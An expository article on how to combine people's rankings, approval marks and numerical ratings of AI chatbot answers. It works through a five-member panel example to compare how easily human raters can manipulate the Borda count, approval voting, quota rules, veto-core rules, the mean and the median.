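# Approval, Ratings or Rankings: Which Way of Collecting Judgements about AI Behaviour Is Hardest to Manipulate

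## Ways of asking people about AI behaviour, and what counts as manipulation

AI companies, and sometimes public bodies, ask people how AI systems should behave. They may ask users, paid annotators or members of affected communities to judge a chatbot's answers, a kind of behaviour such as refusing a request, or a written principle for a model to follow. People can rank these options, approve the ones they find acceptable, or rate each on a numerical scale. Because people disagree, someone has to combine their judgements, and the result is used to decide something about the system. A person who expects this may have a reason to misreport what she thinks. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, has studied the same problem in elections for half a century, and researchers have recently begun to apply its results to AI.

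### One view in three forms

Suppose a developer asks a panel of five how its chatbot should respond when a user wants to know whether assisted dying ought to be legal. The panel's verdict will shape the model's default behaviour on questions of this kind. Answer A sets out the arguments on both sides and takes no position. Answer B does the same and then adds a view on which side is stronger. Answer C declines to discuss the matter and points to other sources. Answer D argues for one side only. The members' honest opinions, in each of the three forms, are these:

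| Panel member | Ranking | Approval set | Ratings of A, B, C, D (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | A, B, C, D | A, B | 9, 6, 3, 0 |
| Karim | A, B, C, D | A | 8, 5, 2, 1 |
| Lena | B, A, C, D | A, B, C | 7, 8, 5, 0 |
| Marek | B, A, C, D | A, B | 7, 9, 3, 1 |
| Nora | B, A, C, D | B | 4, 10, 2, 0 |

A ranking orders the options from best to worst. Joan's ranking shows that she prefers C to D, but not that she would be content with B and unhappy with C. An approval set lists the options a rater marks as acceptable, in no order. Joan's shows where she draws the line, but not that she likes A better than B. Ratings give each option a number on a fixed scale, so they show both an order and the distances between options. The numbers alone do not show which options a rater would accept, since Karim rejects B at 5 and Lena accepts C at 5.

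One can derive a ranking from a set of ratings if no two are equal, but not from an approval set. Endriss (2013), in *Sincerity and manipulation under approval voting*, notes that with more than three options there are more possible rankings than approval sets (24 against 16 for four options), so an approval set cannot contain the information in a ranking. Nor does a ranking determine an approval set, because it does not fix the approval threshold, the point in a rater's ordering above which she marks options acceptable. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models vote tactically, therefore treats the top half of a voter's ranking as the honest approval set by convention. On the panel, this convention would give the correct approval sets for Joan and Marek but not for the other three.

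The most common form in AI work is the pairwise comparison, a ranking of just two responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists ratings, critiques and written demonstrations among the alternatives, but comparisons are the usual input to reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score AI outputs. OpenAI has collected both rankings and acceptability marks.

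### Rules and decisions

Each form of question allows more than one way of combining the answers. For rankings, the Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. On the panel, B gets 13 points, A 12, C 5 and D none. Majority comparison takes the options two at a time, and B beats A by three members to two. For approval sets, an approval count picks the option that the most raters accept, and A and B tie at four. A quota rule passes every option that at least a fixed share of raters accept. A and B both pass at a quota of four-fifths, but no option passes if the quota is unanimity. Ratings can be combined by taking the mean, which is 7.6 for B and 7.0 for A, or the median (the middle rating when they are sorted), which is 8 for B and 7 for A.

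The rule used to combine rankings can change which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 raters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. A claim that rankings are easy to manipulate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

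It also needs to include the decision that the result serves. The developer may want one best response, a list of permitted behaviours, or a score for use in training. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts an election, which produces a winner or a short list of winners, with training from human feedback, which needs a function that can score responses no rater has seen. The decision changes what a rater stands to gain. If only one answer can become the default, A loses if B wins, so Joan has some reason to understate her opinion of B. If the developer is drawing up a list of permitted behaviours, B can be included without hurting A's chances. As long as Joan judges each answer on its own merits, she then has no reason to hide that she finds B acceptable.

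### What counts as manipulation

A rater manipulates when she misreports her judgement to get a result she likes better. A rule is manipulable if this works in at least one situation, and strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Joan wants A to win outright, and each form gives her a different way to try to manipulate the result.

With rankings, Joan can lie about order. She really places B second but submits A, C, D, B, which puts it last. Ranking a strong rival lower than one really places it is called burying. Under the Borda count, B falls from 13 points to 11 while A stays at 12, so A wins. Under majority comparison, the same lie achieves nothing here, because Joan's honest ranking already put A above B.

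With approval sets, she can shift her threshold. She withdraws her mark from B, which breaks the tie, and A wins by four to three. Her new approval set contains only A, her true favourite. Theorists call an approval set sincere if it never accepts an option while rejecting another the rater likes better, so her old and new sets are both sincere. Endriss points out that truthfulness is not well defined for this kind of ballot, since a single ordering is compatible with several sincere sets. *How long is a piece of string?* (2017) puts the number at one more than the number of options, which makes five for the panel's four answers, and notes that a voter can still manipulate by choosing among sincere sets.

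The exception is a rater with dichotomous preferences, who sorts the options into good and bad and is indifferent within each group, so only one approval set separates the good from the bad. Most people do not have such preferences about most things, and Joan does not. She has misreported if "acceptable" means something definite to her, but if it means little more than "worth supporting today", there was no fact to misreport. A study that counts only insincere approval sets can find no manipulation even when several people on the panel have moved their thresholds for tactical reasons.

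With ratings, Joan can exaggerate how much she prefers A to B in order to change the collective result. She reports 10, 2, 1, 0 instead of 9, 6, 3, 0, which still puts A, B, C and D in her true order. The mean for A rises to 7.2, the mean for B drops to 6.8, and A wins. The medians do not change.

A result can also be distorted without anyone manipulating it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists fatigue over a long annotation session as one source of labels that don't match what the annotator prefers. Raters also use scales differently, so one person may give a 7 where another who holds the same opinion gives a 9. Statistical models of ratings can include a separate term for people who score everything high. Without such context, a harsh rater's honest 2 looks the same in the data as a 2 given to manipulate the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning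 from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic raters, who have preferences of their own and want a model that suits them, from the adversaries studied in work on corrupted data, who just tamper with a fraction of the data.

People can also manipulate a result by using several accounts. If Joan registers five times, she can submit five honest ballots and still swing the result. A rule that stops people from gaining by lying may not prevent this. A rule is called false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues remark that this property matters for voting over the internet but hardly at all for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands.

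### Who has a motive

Manipulation is worth the effort only for raters with a stake in the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labelers who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. Others could include a campaign group that hears of a public consultation on chatbot answers about assisted dying, or a firm whose products an assistant might recommend.

A paid annotator, by contrast, usually has little reason to bury an answer. She may judge a long run of answers on subjects she does not care about, for a model she may never use, which gives her a reason to finish quickly. According to Conitzer and colleagues, earlier projects recruited paid evaluators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Dai and Fleisig think that poor incentives, incomplete directions and cognitive biases are "perhaps more common" than strategic evaluators.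 They also hold that strategyproofness is less pressing when there are very many options and the output is a scoring function instead of a single winner. They state this without proof, and it fits annotators much better than a panel like Joan's, where there are four options and everyone knows what is at stake.

### Measures of manipulability

The simplest test of a voting rule is whether anyone can ever manipulate it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that the standard definition assumes the worst case, in which the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot, because nobody can tell in advance what a real manipulator will know. This makes the test strict, since a rule fails if manipulation is possible in even one contrived situation.

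A different measure is how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) describes an old approach that calculates the share of preference profiles (complete sets of everybody's rankings) in which some voter could gain by lying. Five raters ranking four options can produce nearly eight million profiles. The result depends on how likely we assume each profile to be. Treating them all as equally likely is common, but it is unrealistic for a panel whose members all put D last.

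Researchers have also studied how much one rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a relaxed standard, ε-strategyproofness, which allows a rater to gain by misreporting, but never by more than a fixed amount ε in expectation. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure the gain as the number of extra copies of her honest vote a rater would need, in the worst case, to do as well as with her best lie. For the Borda count, this is the number of options minus two, however many people vote. That exactly matches Joan's case, where two more members who shared her honest ranking would have given A 18 points and B 17, the same victory she got by burying B.

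Manipulation also depends on what the rater knows. Joan's lie worked because B led by a single point and C was far behind. If C had been close, her lie might have made C win. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) sorts rules into those that nobody can manipulate, those that only a fully informed voter can manipulate, and those that a voter with limited information can still manipulate. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011), looked for false ballots that might help a voter and could never hurt. They found that under many common rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no such ballot, but that many rules lose this immunity as voters learn more. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on voters' ignorance, which they compare to relying on obscurity for computer security.

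These measures disagree sharply about the Borda count. Berker and colleagues measure how many honest votes a lie can be worth. They prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win in some election can guarantee a lower number than Borda across all electorate sizes. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, does far worse. With 101 voters and four options, a lie can be worth 100 honest votes under instant runoff, compared with two under Borda. But when Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained neural networks to vote strategically on partial information and measured their average gain, they found Borda highly manipulable and instant runoff quite resistant.

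These findings are compatible because Berker and colleagues measure how large the worst lie is, while Holliday and colleagues measure how much a partly informed voter gains on average by lying. The median's manipulability also depends on the measure. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) places the median among the most manipulable rules of its family when they are compared by the preferences that could ever make lying beneficial, but adds that a voter with little information may still be unable to lie safely. The question of which method is hardest to manipulate therefore has no answer unless it specifies a measure.

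### The choice of format for AI feedback

In a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of feedback format as a question for social choice theory. They propose that a format should be natural for people to use, informative about their values, and usable for aligning a system. Open-ended text meets the first two conditions but, with the methods of the time, not the third. Sorting responses alphabetically is natural and usable but reveals nothing about people's values. Approval marks, comparisons, rankings and ratings all remain options, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that evaluators might even choose their own format, including imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9".

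The paper discusses strategic feedback separately from the three conditions, which do not include resistance to manipulation. In its worked example, an evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developer takes the mean, her honest rating produces 5, while a rating of 0 lowers the result to 4, which is closer to what she thinks is right. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The paper calls the median strategyproof in this setting, provided the evaluator's only goal is to bring the collective rating of that response closer to the one she thinks it deserves.

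Joan does not meet the condition, because she wants A to finish above B and would be glad to see B's collective rating fall well below the 6 she honestly gives it. B's median stayed at 8 in her panel because her 6 was already below it. If hers had been the middle rating, she could have reduced B's median by lowering her rating.

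## Theorems on rankings and approval sets

### Rankings of three or more options

Joan manipulated the Borda count by burying B, and no other rule for combining rankings that a developer would want to use can prevent every such lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, explains that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that covers at least three options, accepts any ranking from any rater, and always returns exactly one winner. Every such rule is dictatorial (one fixed rater's favourite always wins), has an option that can never win, or is manipulable. A developer consulting a panel can hardly let one member decide everything or rule out an option in advance, so she is left with a manipulable rule.

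The theorem guarantees only that some set of ballots gives somebody a reason to lie, but under the Borda count the lies can do considerable harm. Karim shares Joan's wish that A should beat B, while Lena, Marek and Nora want B to beat A. Suppose each of the five puts the rival of her or his favourite last:

| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 12 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Only Joan buries B | 12 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
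| Joan and Karim bury B; Lena, Marek and Nora bury A | 6 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

C wins, so the chatbot will decline to discuss assisted dying, although every member of the panel prefers both A and B to that.

Under the Borda count, a computer can quickly find a lie of this kind or show that none will work, however many options there are. Conitzer and Walsh describe a procedure for a rater who knows the other ballots. She puts the option she wants to win in first place, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that would not overtake it from there. If no remaining option fits, no lie will make her chosen option win. For instant runoff, the same problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This does not protect a panel with four options, because Joan could try all 24 rankings by hand.

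Rankings are much harder to manipulate when there are only two options. The theorem does not apply, and majority choice is strategyproof, since voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win. The same is true if one of the two needs a larger share to win, say two-thirds.

The pairwise comparisons used in AI work aren't necessarily safe from manipulation, because safety depends on the number of possible results and a developer usually pools comparisons of many different pairs. An option's Borda score equals the number of comparisons it wins across all raters. Joan could therefore have buried B by falsely choosing C over B and D over B in two of her six comparisons.

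### Ballots of any form

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rankings, but Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers approval sets and ratings. It applies to any procedure in which each participant chooses a message from a fixed list and a formula turns the messages into one outcome. The message can be a ranking, an approval set, a column of ratings or anything else. The procedure is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense if every participant, whatever her preferences, has a message that serves her at least as well as any other, no matter what the rest send. Gibbard proved that no procedure of this kind is strategyproof if three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator.

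A method can fail to be strategyproof without requiring a rater to reverse her true order. Approval sets fail because no single threshold is best in every situation. The blog post *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?*, which explains a 1978 paper by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, illustrates this with a voter who prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose the other voters have given A and B 100 marks each and C only 10. She should accept A alone, because accepting B as well would leave the tie in place. If A instead has 10 marks while B and C have 100 each, she should accept both A and B, because A cannot win and her mark for B keeps C out. Whether she should accept B depends on whether she fears that B will beat A or that C will beat B.

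Ratings fall under Gibbard's theorem for the same reason. A rater who wants A to beat B may do best to give B the lowest rating, but if her main concern is to stop C from winning, she may do best to give B the highest.

Using chance in the rule helps only to a limited extent. Conitzer and Walsh also report Gibbard's 1977 result that a strategyproof rule with a lottery must be a random mixture of rules in which at most one rater's ballot counts and rules in which at most two options can win. For example, the developer could draw a panel member's name at random and adopt that person's favourite. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but D would become the default if the person drawn liked it best, even if everybody else on the panel hated it.

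### Raters who see only good and bad

Gibbard's theorems assume that raters may have any preferences at all. Some restrictions on those preferences eliminate manipulation. For example, if the options lie along a line and each rater likes them less the further they are from her favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. Brams and Fishburn found that approval voting is strategyproof for a voter if and only if her preferences are dichotomous.

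If a rater cares only that the chatbot doesn't take a side on assisted dying, she is equally happy with A and C, which take no position, and equally unhappy with B and D. We assume that a fixed order settles any ties. Her honest approval set contains just A and C, and any other set can be turned into it by adding A or C if they are missing and removing B or D if they are present. Adding A raises only A's count, so either the winner stays the same or A becomes the winner, and she likes nothing better than A. Removing B lowers only B's count, so the result can change only if B was winning, and she likes nothing less than B. The same reasoning applies to adding C and removing D. Since none of these steps can make the result worse for her, her honest ballot is at least as good as any other, whatever the other raters do.

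The same argument shows that a rater with more than two levels of preference never has a reason to reject an option from her top level or accept one from her bottom level. It does not show which of the options in between she should accept.

How often raters meet the condition is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorem. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* argues that many voters nearly meet it, among them single-issue voters and those who would accept any candidate of one party. It adds that a tired voter facing a crowded ballot may adopt the goal of electing somebody acceptable. Raters who screen chatbot answers for a single fault, such as revealing a private address, could well think this way, though Joan does not.

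### Where strategic raters draw the line

With three levels of preference, a rater who follows Brams and Fishburn's advice accepts her favourites, rejects the options she likes least, and may accept or reject any of the options in the middle. Whichever middle options she accepts, her approval set is sincere, because she likes them all equally and so never rejects an option she prefers to one she accepts.

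With four levels of preference, an insincere approval set can be the best one. Suppose Joan knows that the contest will be either between A and B or between C and D, but doesn't know which. If she accepts A and C, she helps A in one contest and C in the other. Accepting only A wouldn't affect a contest between C and D, and accepting A, B and C wouldn't affect one between A and B. Her best approval set therefore accepts C and rejects B, even though she prefers B to C.

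This result arises only in odd circumstances, because Joan has to believe that a contest between A and B and one between C and D are both possible, but one between B and C is not. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, points out that a voter who knows exactly how the others will vote never needs to skip a candidate in this way, because some sincere ballot will do at least as well. Joan gains from skipping B only because she is uncertain which contest will happen.

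In 2009 Jean-François Laslier studied approval voting in a large electorate whose members know roughly which candidates are ahead. In his model, a voter's best response is to follow what he called the leader rule. She approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner, and she approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. She compares candidates this way because one ballot matters only in a near-tie for first place, and the likeliest such tie is with the expected winner for most candidates and with the runner-up for the expected winner.

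An approval set chosen in this way is always sincere, because anything Joan likes better than an option she accepts also passes the test. But the set depends heavily on what she expects, even when her opinions of the four answers stay the same. If she expects A and B to take the first two places, in either order, she accepts only A. If she expects B to lead and C to come second, she accepts A and B. If she expects D to lead, she accepts A, B and C. A public consultation with thousands of participants and a published running count would come close to Laslier's assumptions, but a panel of five would not.

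### Whether a shifted threshold is a lie

Defenders of approval voting reply that moving a threshold isn't lying. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* argues this by comparing two voters with the same ranking. One sees her second choice as a good backup and the other sees it as a lesser evil, and approval sets let them express this difference.

LeGrand uses "weak sincerity" for what theorists usually call sincerity. A strongly sincere ballot must also separate any two options when the voter prefers one to the other. An approval set has only two levels, so it cannot be strongly sincere for a voter with three or more levels of preference. LeGrand concludes that voters never gain by departing from weak sincerity under approval voting, though they sometimes can under the Borda count, instant runoff and plurality voting (where each voter names one favourite).

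This is a real advantage of approval sets. Joan's buried ranking falsely places D above B, while her tactical approval set is consistent with her true order. Ranked ballots can also force people to misstate their order to give effect to a preference they have already stated. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* cites a 2022 instant-runoff election in Alaska. More than 33,000 voters ranked Sarah Palin first and Nick Begich second, and Mary Peltola won. Fewer than 3,000 of these voters could have helped Begich beat Peltola, whom they liked less, by falsely ranking him first. With approval sets, they could have supported Begich against Peltola without placing him above Palin.

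Tactical approval can also do less damage than burying. If all five members of the panel accept only their favourite, B wins by three marks to two and C gets none, whereas C won when everyone buried. But this does not hold for every panel. In a panel of ten, suppose three raters like A best and find B acceptable, three like B best and find A acceptable, and four accept only C. Honest marks give A and B six each and C four. If the supporters of A and B both withdraw their marks from the other's favourite, A and B fall to three each and C wins, even though six raters like it least.

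The reply has another weakness for AI feedback, because the developer may want to know which answers people really find acceptable. Four of the five panel members honestly accept B. If Joan withdraws her mark, the developer sees an acceptance rate of 60 per cent instead of 80 and concludes that two members object to B, when only Karim does. Conitzer and Walsh list loss of information among the harms of manipulation, since nobody can tell afterwards how popular an option really was. Here the information is lost even though Joan's approval set is sincere in the technical sense.

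The developer would do better to define "acceptable" in the question, for instance as an answer the rater would not want the company to prevent, than to define the honest threshold mathematically. Joan would then be misreporting if she rejected B for tactical reasons, though she would still have the same motive to do it. LeGrand describes a mathematical standard, due to Samuel Merrill, under which a voter accepts exactly those options that she values above her own average. Applied to the panel's ratings, it gives the correct approval sets for Joan, Marek and Nora, but it would make Karim accept B, which he finds unacceptable, and Lena reject C, which she accepts.

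### Lists of permitted behaviours

The motive weakens when the developer is drawing up a list of permitted answers, because a quota rule gives each answer a separate vote with two possible results, permitted or not. Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in *Voting by Committees* (1991) that quota rules are strategyproof when raters have separable preferences, meaning that whether a rater wants an answer on the list does not depend on which other answers are on it. They also proved that quota rules are the only strategyproof rules for such preferences among those that treat all raters alike, treat all answers alike and can produce every possible list.

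This condition is much weaker than dichotomous preferences. Joan can like A far better than B and still do best by marking both. She only needs a view on whether each answer belongs on the list, and that view can't depend on what else is on it. The condition would fail if, for example, she wanted B permitted only if A is permitted too, so that users can also get an answer without an opinion.

More often, separability fails because of what the developer does with the list. Suppose the quota is four-fifths, so that A and B both pass, and the developer then picks one permitted answer as the default. Joan can withdraw her mark from B, which lowers B's support to three-fifths and leaves A as the only candidate. If the chatbot instead alternates between permitted answers, she can make A appear more often in the same way. Conitzer and Walsh make this point about voting rules that return a set of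 winners. Some of these rules are strategyproof under suitable assumptions, but if a fixed procedure then picks one winner from the set, the result is a single-winner rule and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. To keep the strategyproofness of quota rules, a developer therefore needs to commit in advance to using the list only as a record of which answers are permitted.

### A limited number of places

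A company that asks the public for principles may have room for only a few. The obvious method is to choose the k principles that the most raters accept. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, notes that under this method a rater cannot get more of the principles she accepts chosen by misreporting. She can misreport only by approving a principle she rejects, which can only help that principle, or by withholding approval from one she accepts, which can only hurt it.

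That guarantee treats all the options a rater accepts as equally good. Peters observes that somebody who accepts a, b and c may still prefer a selection containing only a to one containing b and c. Options compete when the number of places is fixed, unlike under a quota rule. If A and B are tied for the last place, Joan has the same reason to drop B as she would if there were only one place.

Choosing the k most accepted options can also shut out minorities. In Peters's example, nine voters fill three places. Five accept a, b and c, and the other four accept only d. The places go to a, b and c, so almost half of the voters get nothing they accept. Proportional Approval Voting avoids this by counting 1 point for the first chosen option a voter accepts, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picking the set with the most points. In the example, a, b and c get about 9.2 points,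 while a, b and d get 11.5.

Diminishing returns create a new reason to misreport, since a rater who seems to have been given less has a stronger claim on the next place. Peters gives an example with five voters and three places. Three voters accept a, b and c, and two accept a, b and d. The rule chooses a, b and c, which scores 8.5 points against about 8.2 for a, b and d. If one of the two voters who accept d pretends to accept only d, the score for a, b and c drops to 7 and the score for a, b and d drops to about 7.3, so a, b and d wins. That voter then gets all three of the options she accepts instead of two. Theorists call this free riding because she could safely stop supporting a and b while others still supported them.

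Peters proved that no rule for filling k places can avoid the problem altogether. His proportionality condition is very weak. It applies only when the voters divide into groups whose members all accept the same options, and no two groups accept any option in common. If a group with at least 1/k of the voters accepts only one option, that option must get a place. His strategyproofness condition is also weak, and requires only that no voter can gain by leaving accepted options off her ballot. When k is at least three, there are more options than places, and the number of voters is divisible by k, no rule satisfies both conditions and also avoids choosing options that nobody accepts.

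Peters found the core of the proof with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. It concerns three voters, four options and three places. At the start, one voter accepts a and b, another only c, and another only d. Proportionality requires that c and d get places, so the third place goes to a or b, and we can suppose it goes to a. Peters then changes the ballots one at a time, and after each change his conditions leave only one possible selection. In the final set of ballots, one voter could gain by dropping an option, because that would restore the starting ballots, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

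The result doesn't cover selections of one or two options, and for small electorates whose size is not a multiple of k, the solver found rules that satisfy the conditions. With a slightly stronger form of proportionality, however, the impossibility holds for every electorate of at least k² voters. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) extends the conflict to elections in which one option can take several places, as a political party can. It also tests a far weaker requirement, that voters who accept none of the chosen options should be unable to gain by lying. Almost all commonly studied rules fail even that, but the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which leaves as few voters as possible without any option they accept, meets it.

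### Collective consent and minority vetoes

The conflict between protecting minorities and preventing manipulation reappears when the list can have any length. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, with AI outputs among their examples. They prove that only quota rules meet four conditions: whether an option passes depends only on which raters accept it, the raters' identities make no difference, options that every rater values equally get the same verdict, and an extra acceptance never causes an option to fail. None of these conditions is directly about honesty, but the first and last also make it safe for Joan to mark B.

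Dong and colleagues object that a quota rule only counts rejections, so it cannot distinguish scattered raters who mildly dislike an option from a united minority that ranks it near the bottom. Their main remedy, the Disapproval Veto Core, uses both approval sets and rankings. A group of s out of n raters can block an option if every member marks it unacceptable and the options that all members prefer to it make up more than 1 − s/n of all options.

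With four options, a group that ranks an option third agrees that two of the options, or half, are better. Half is greater than 1 − s/n only if the group contains more than half of the raters. If the group ranks the option last, it agrees that three-quarters of the options are better. Three-quarters is greater than 1 − s/n if the group contains more than a quarter of the raters.

Dong and colleagues assume that raters report truthfully and leave incentives for future work. The paper describes a game in which raters spend budgets on vetoes, but it uses the game to explain why the rule excludes an option and does not examine false ballots. Their definition still shows how exaggeration could help raters block an answer. Suppose 30 of 100 raters honestly rank the panel's answers A, C, B, D and mark B and D unacceptable, while the other 70 accept B. Because the 30 rank B third, blocking it would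 take more than 50 raters, so B passes. If all 30 move B to last place, the threshold drops to more than 25, and they block it. Under a majority quota, B would pass whatever the 30 reported.

The lie could backfire, because moving B to the bottom raises D to third place and gives up the group's own power to block D. But if at least 26 of the other raters rank D last and mark it unacceptable, they will block it anyway. The 30 can then exaggerate their objection to B without risking letting D through, much as Peters's manipulator relied on others to support a and b.

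This manipulation works even when the raters are judging a list of permitted behaviours and everybody has separable preferences. The 30 raters want B off the list, and their marks are honest. They lie only about the order, which a quota rule would not have used.

The paper's preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, measures a group against the number of raters who accept the option instead of against all raters. Applied to four options, its definition gives the following shares, assuming that everybody outside the group accepts the option:

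| Place the group gives the option | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Majority quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cannot block | more than 1/2 | more than 1/2 |
| Second | more than 3/4 | more than 3/7 | more than 1/2 |
| Third | more than 1/2 | more than 1/3 | more than 1/2 |
| Last | more than 1/4 | more than 1/5 | more than 1/2 |

When a group of raters moves an option from third place to last, the share of raters needed to block it falls from half to a quarter under the Disapproval Veto Core, and from a third to a fifth under the approval-weighted version. The approval-weighted rule therefore has a narrower range of group sizes that can block the option only by telling this lie, though it also gives smaller groups a veto.

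Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets. One was CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which annotators ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The researchers used 319 prompts and counted every unflagged response as accepted. On 50 prompts, the majority quota passed at least one response that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. On 52, the Disapproval Veto Core passed at least one response that fewer than half of the annotators accepted. The approval-weighted rule did neither on any prompt.

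The other datasets were nine political election surveys, 600 artificial elections, 60 cases built from a survey on kidney allocation and 60 built from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The Disapproval Veto Core passed options without majority acceptance in all nine political surveys and in every kidney and Moral Machine case. In the political surveys, typically only 4 per cent of voters accepted the least accepted option it passed. None of the tests replaced raters' rankings with false ones to see whether those raters would gain, so these results concern the quality of the lists when everybody is honest.

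In CoVal and the political surveys, a person can accept an option that she ranks below one she rejects. The researchers had to adjust their rules to handle these conflicts. An insincere approval set like this could be an attempt at manipulation, but it could also come from a careless click or from the rater interpreting the two questions differently.

One of the tests bears on strategy, although Dong and colleagues present it as a test of consistency. They examined a version of the Disapproval Veto Core that doubles every group's blocking power. On 31 of the 319 CoVal prompts, this rule passed a response that some of the raters who rejected it could have blocked by not taking part. This happens because an extra rater who rejects a response but does not share the blocking group's order makes that group a smaller fraction of all raters. The approval-weighted rule does not have this problem,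 because a new rater who rejects a response does not add to the number who accept it.

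## Theorems on numerical ratings: means, medians and exaggeration

A developer can use ratings to set one number, such as how often a chatbot should volunteer an opinion, or to pick a winner by comparing the collective ratings of several options. When the ratings set one number, some rules make exaggeration pointless, provided that each rater has an ideal number and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. When the ratings pick a winner from three or more options, Gibbard's theorem rules out a general solution, so rules should be compared by how much a rater can gain from exaggerating.

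### One score, set by the mean

Suppose the developer asks the panel how often the chatbot should give its own view on contested political questions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and promises to adopt the mean. Karim wants 20, Joan 40, Lena 50, Marek 60 and Nora 90. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 52.

Karim can get a lower result by reporting 0, and once he does, the others have reasons to respond. In the table, the members take turns to give the report that brings the mean as close as possible to what they want:

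| Who revises | Wants | Reports | Mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | – | 52 |
| Karim | 20 | 0 | 48 |
| Joan | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lena | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Marek | 60 | 100 | 58 |
| Nora | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| Lena again | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The reports are now 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and nobody can gain by changing their own. Karim and Joan want a lower mean but already report 0, Marek and Nora want a higher one but already report 100, and Lena wants exactly the current mean of 50.

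*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows why almost everyone ends up giving an extreme rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, one of five raters can move the mean by at most 20 points. If the mean she wants is within the range she can reach, she can produce it exactly. Otherwise she does best to give 0 or 100. With a thousand raters, that range shrinks to a tenth of a point, so hardly anyone has a reason to report a number in between.

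They also prove that the mean has only one equilibrium result, one that no rater can improve on by changing only her own report. With equal weights, this result is the median of the raters' ideals and a set of evenly spaced fixed values. For five raters, the fixed values are 20, 40, 60 and 80, which are the means when one, two, three or four people report 100 and the rest report 0. Adding them to the panel's ideals gives 20, 20, 40, 40, 50, 60, 60, 80 and 90, whose median is 50. In a large population, the equilibrium result equals the percentage of raters who want a higher result.

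The panel would have reached 50 regardless of the order in which its members revised their reports. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) proves that best responses under rules of this type always converge to an equilibrium. It also shows that many rules besides the mean lead strategic raters to the median of their true ratings and a set of fixed values.

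A strategic result of 50 is close to the honest mean of 52, but the gap can be much larger. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that for large populations, if the honest mean is m on a scale from 0 to 1, the strategic result lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. An honest mean of 50 on the developer's scale can therefore become anything from about 29 to 71.

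People with moderate views gain the most, because they have the most room to exaggerate. Suppose 30 per cent of raters want a score of 30 and the other 70 per cent want 0. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 9. If the 30 per cent all report 100 instead, the mean rises to 30, the score they want, and the majority cannot lower it because they are already reporting the lowest possible score.

Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the permitted votes, as Spain, Italy and Portugal do when they let taxpayers direct a small share of their income tax to a church or a charity. If the developer accepted no report above 50, the same 30 per cent could raise the mean only to 15. But this cap would also prevent a public that really wants 80 from getting it, so the developer has to know in advance which end of the scale to limit.

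These results assume that everybody behaves strategically. A mixture of honest and strategic raters can produce a worse result. If Karim, Joan and Lena report honestly while Nora reports 100 and Marek 90, the mean is 60. This is Marek's ideal, and it is further from the honest mean than the result when all five exaggerate.

### The median and Moulin's theorem

The median removes the reason to exaggerate if raters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if each rater has one ideal score and, of any two scores on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. A rater can rank scores on opposite sides in either order, so Lena, who wants 50, may prefer 80 to 45.

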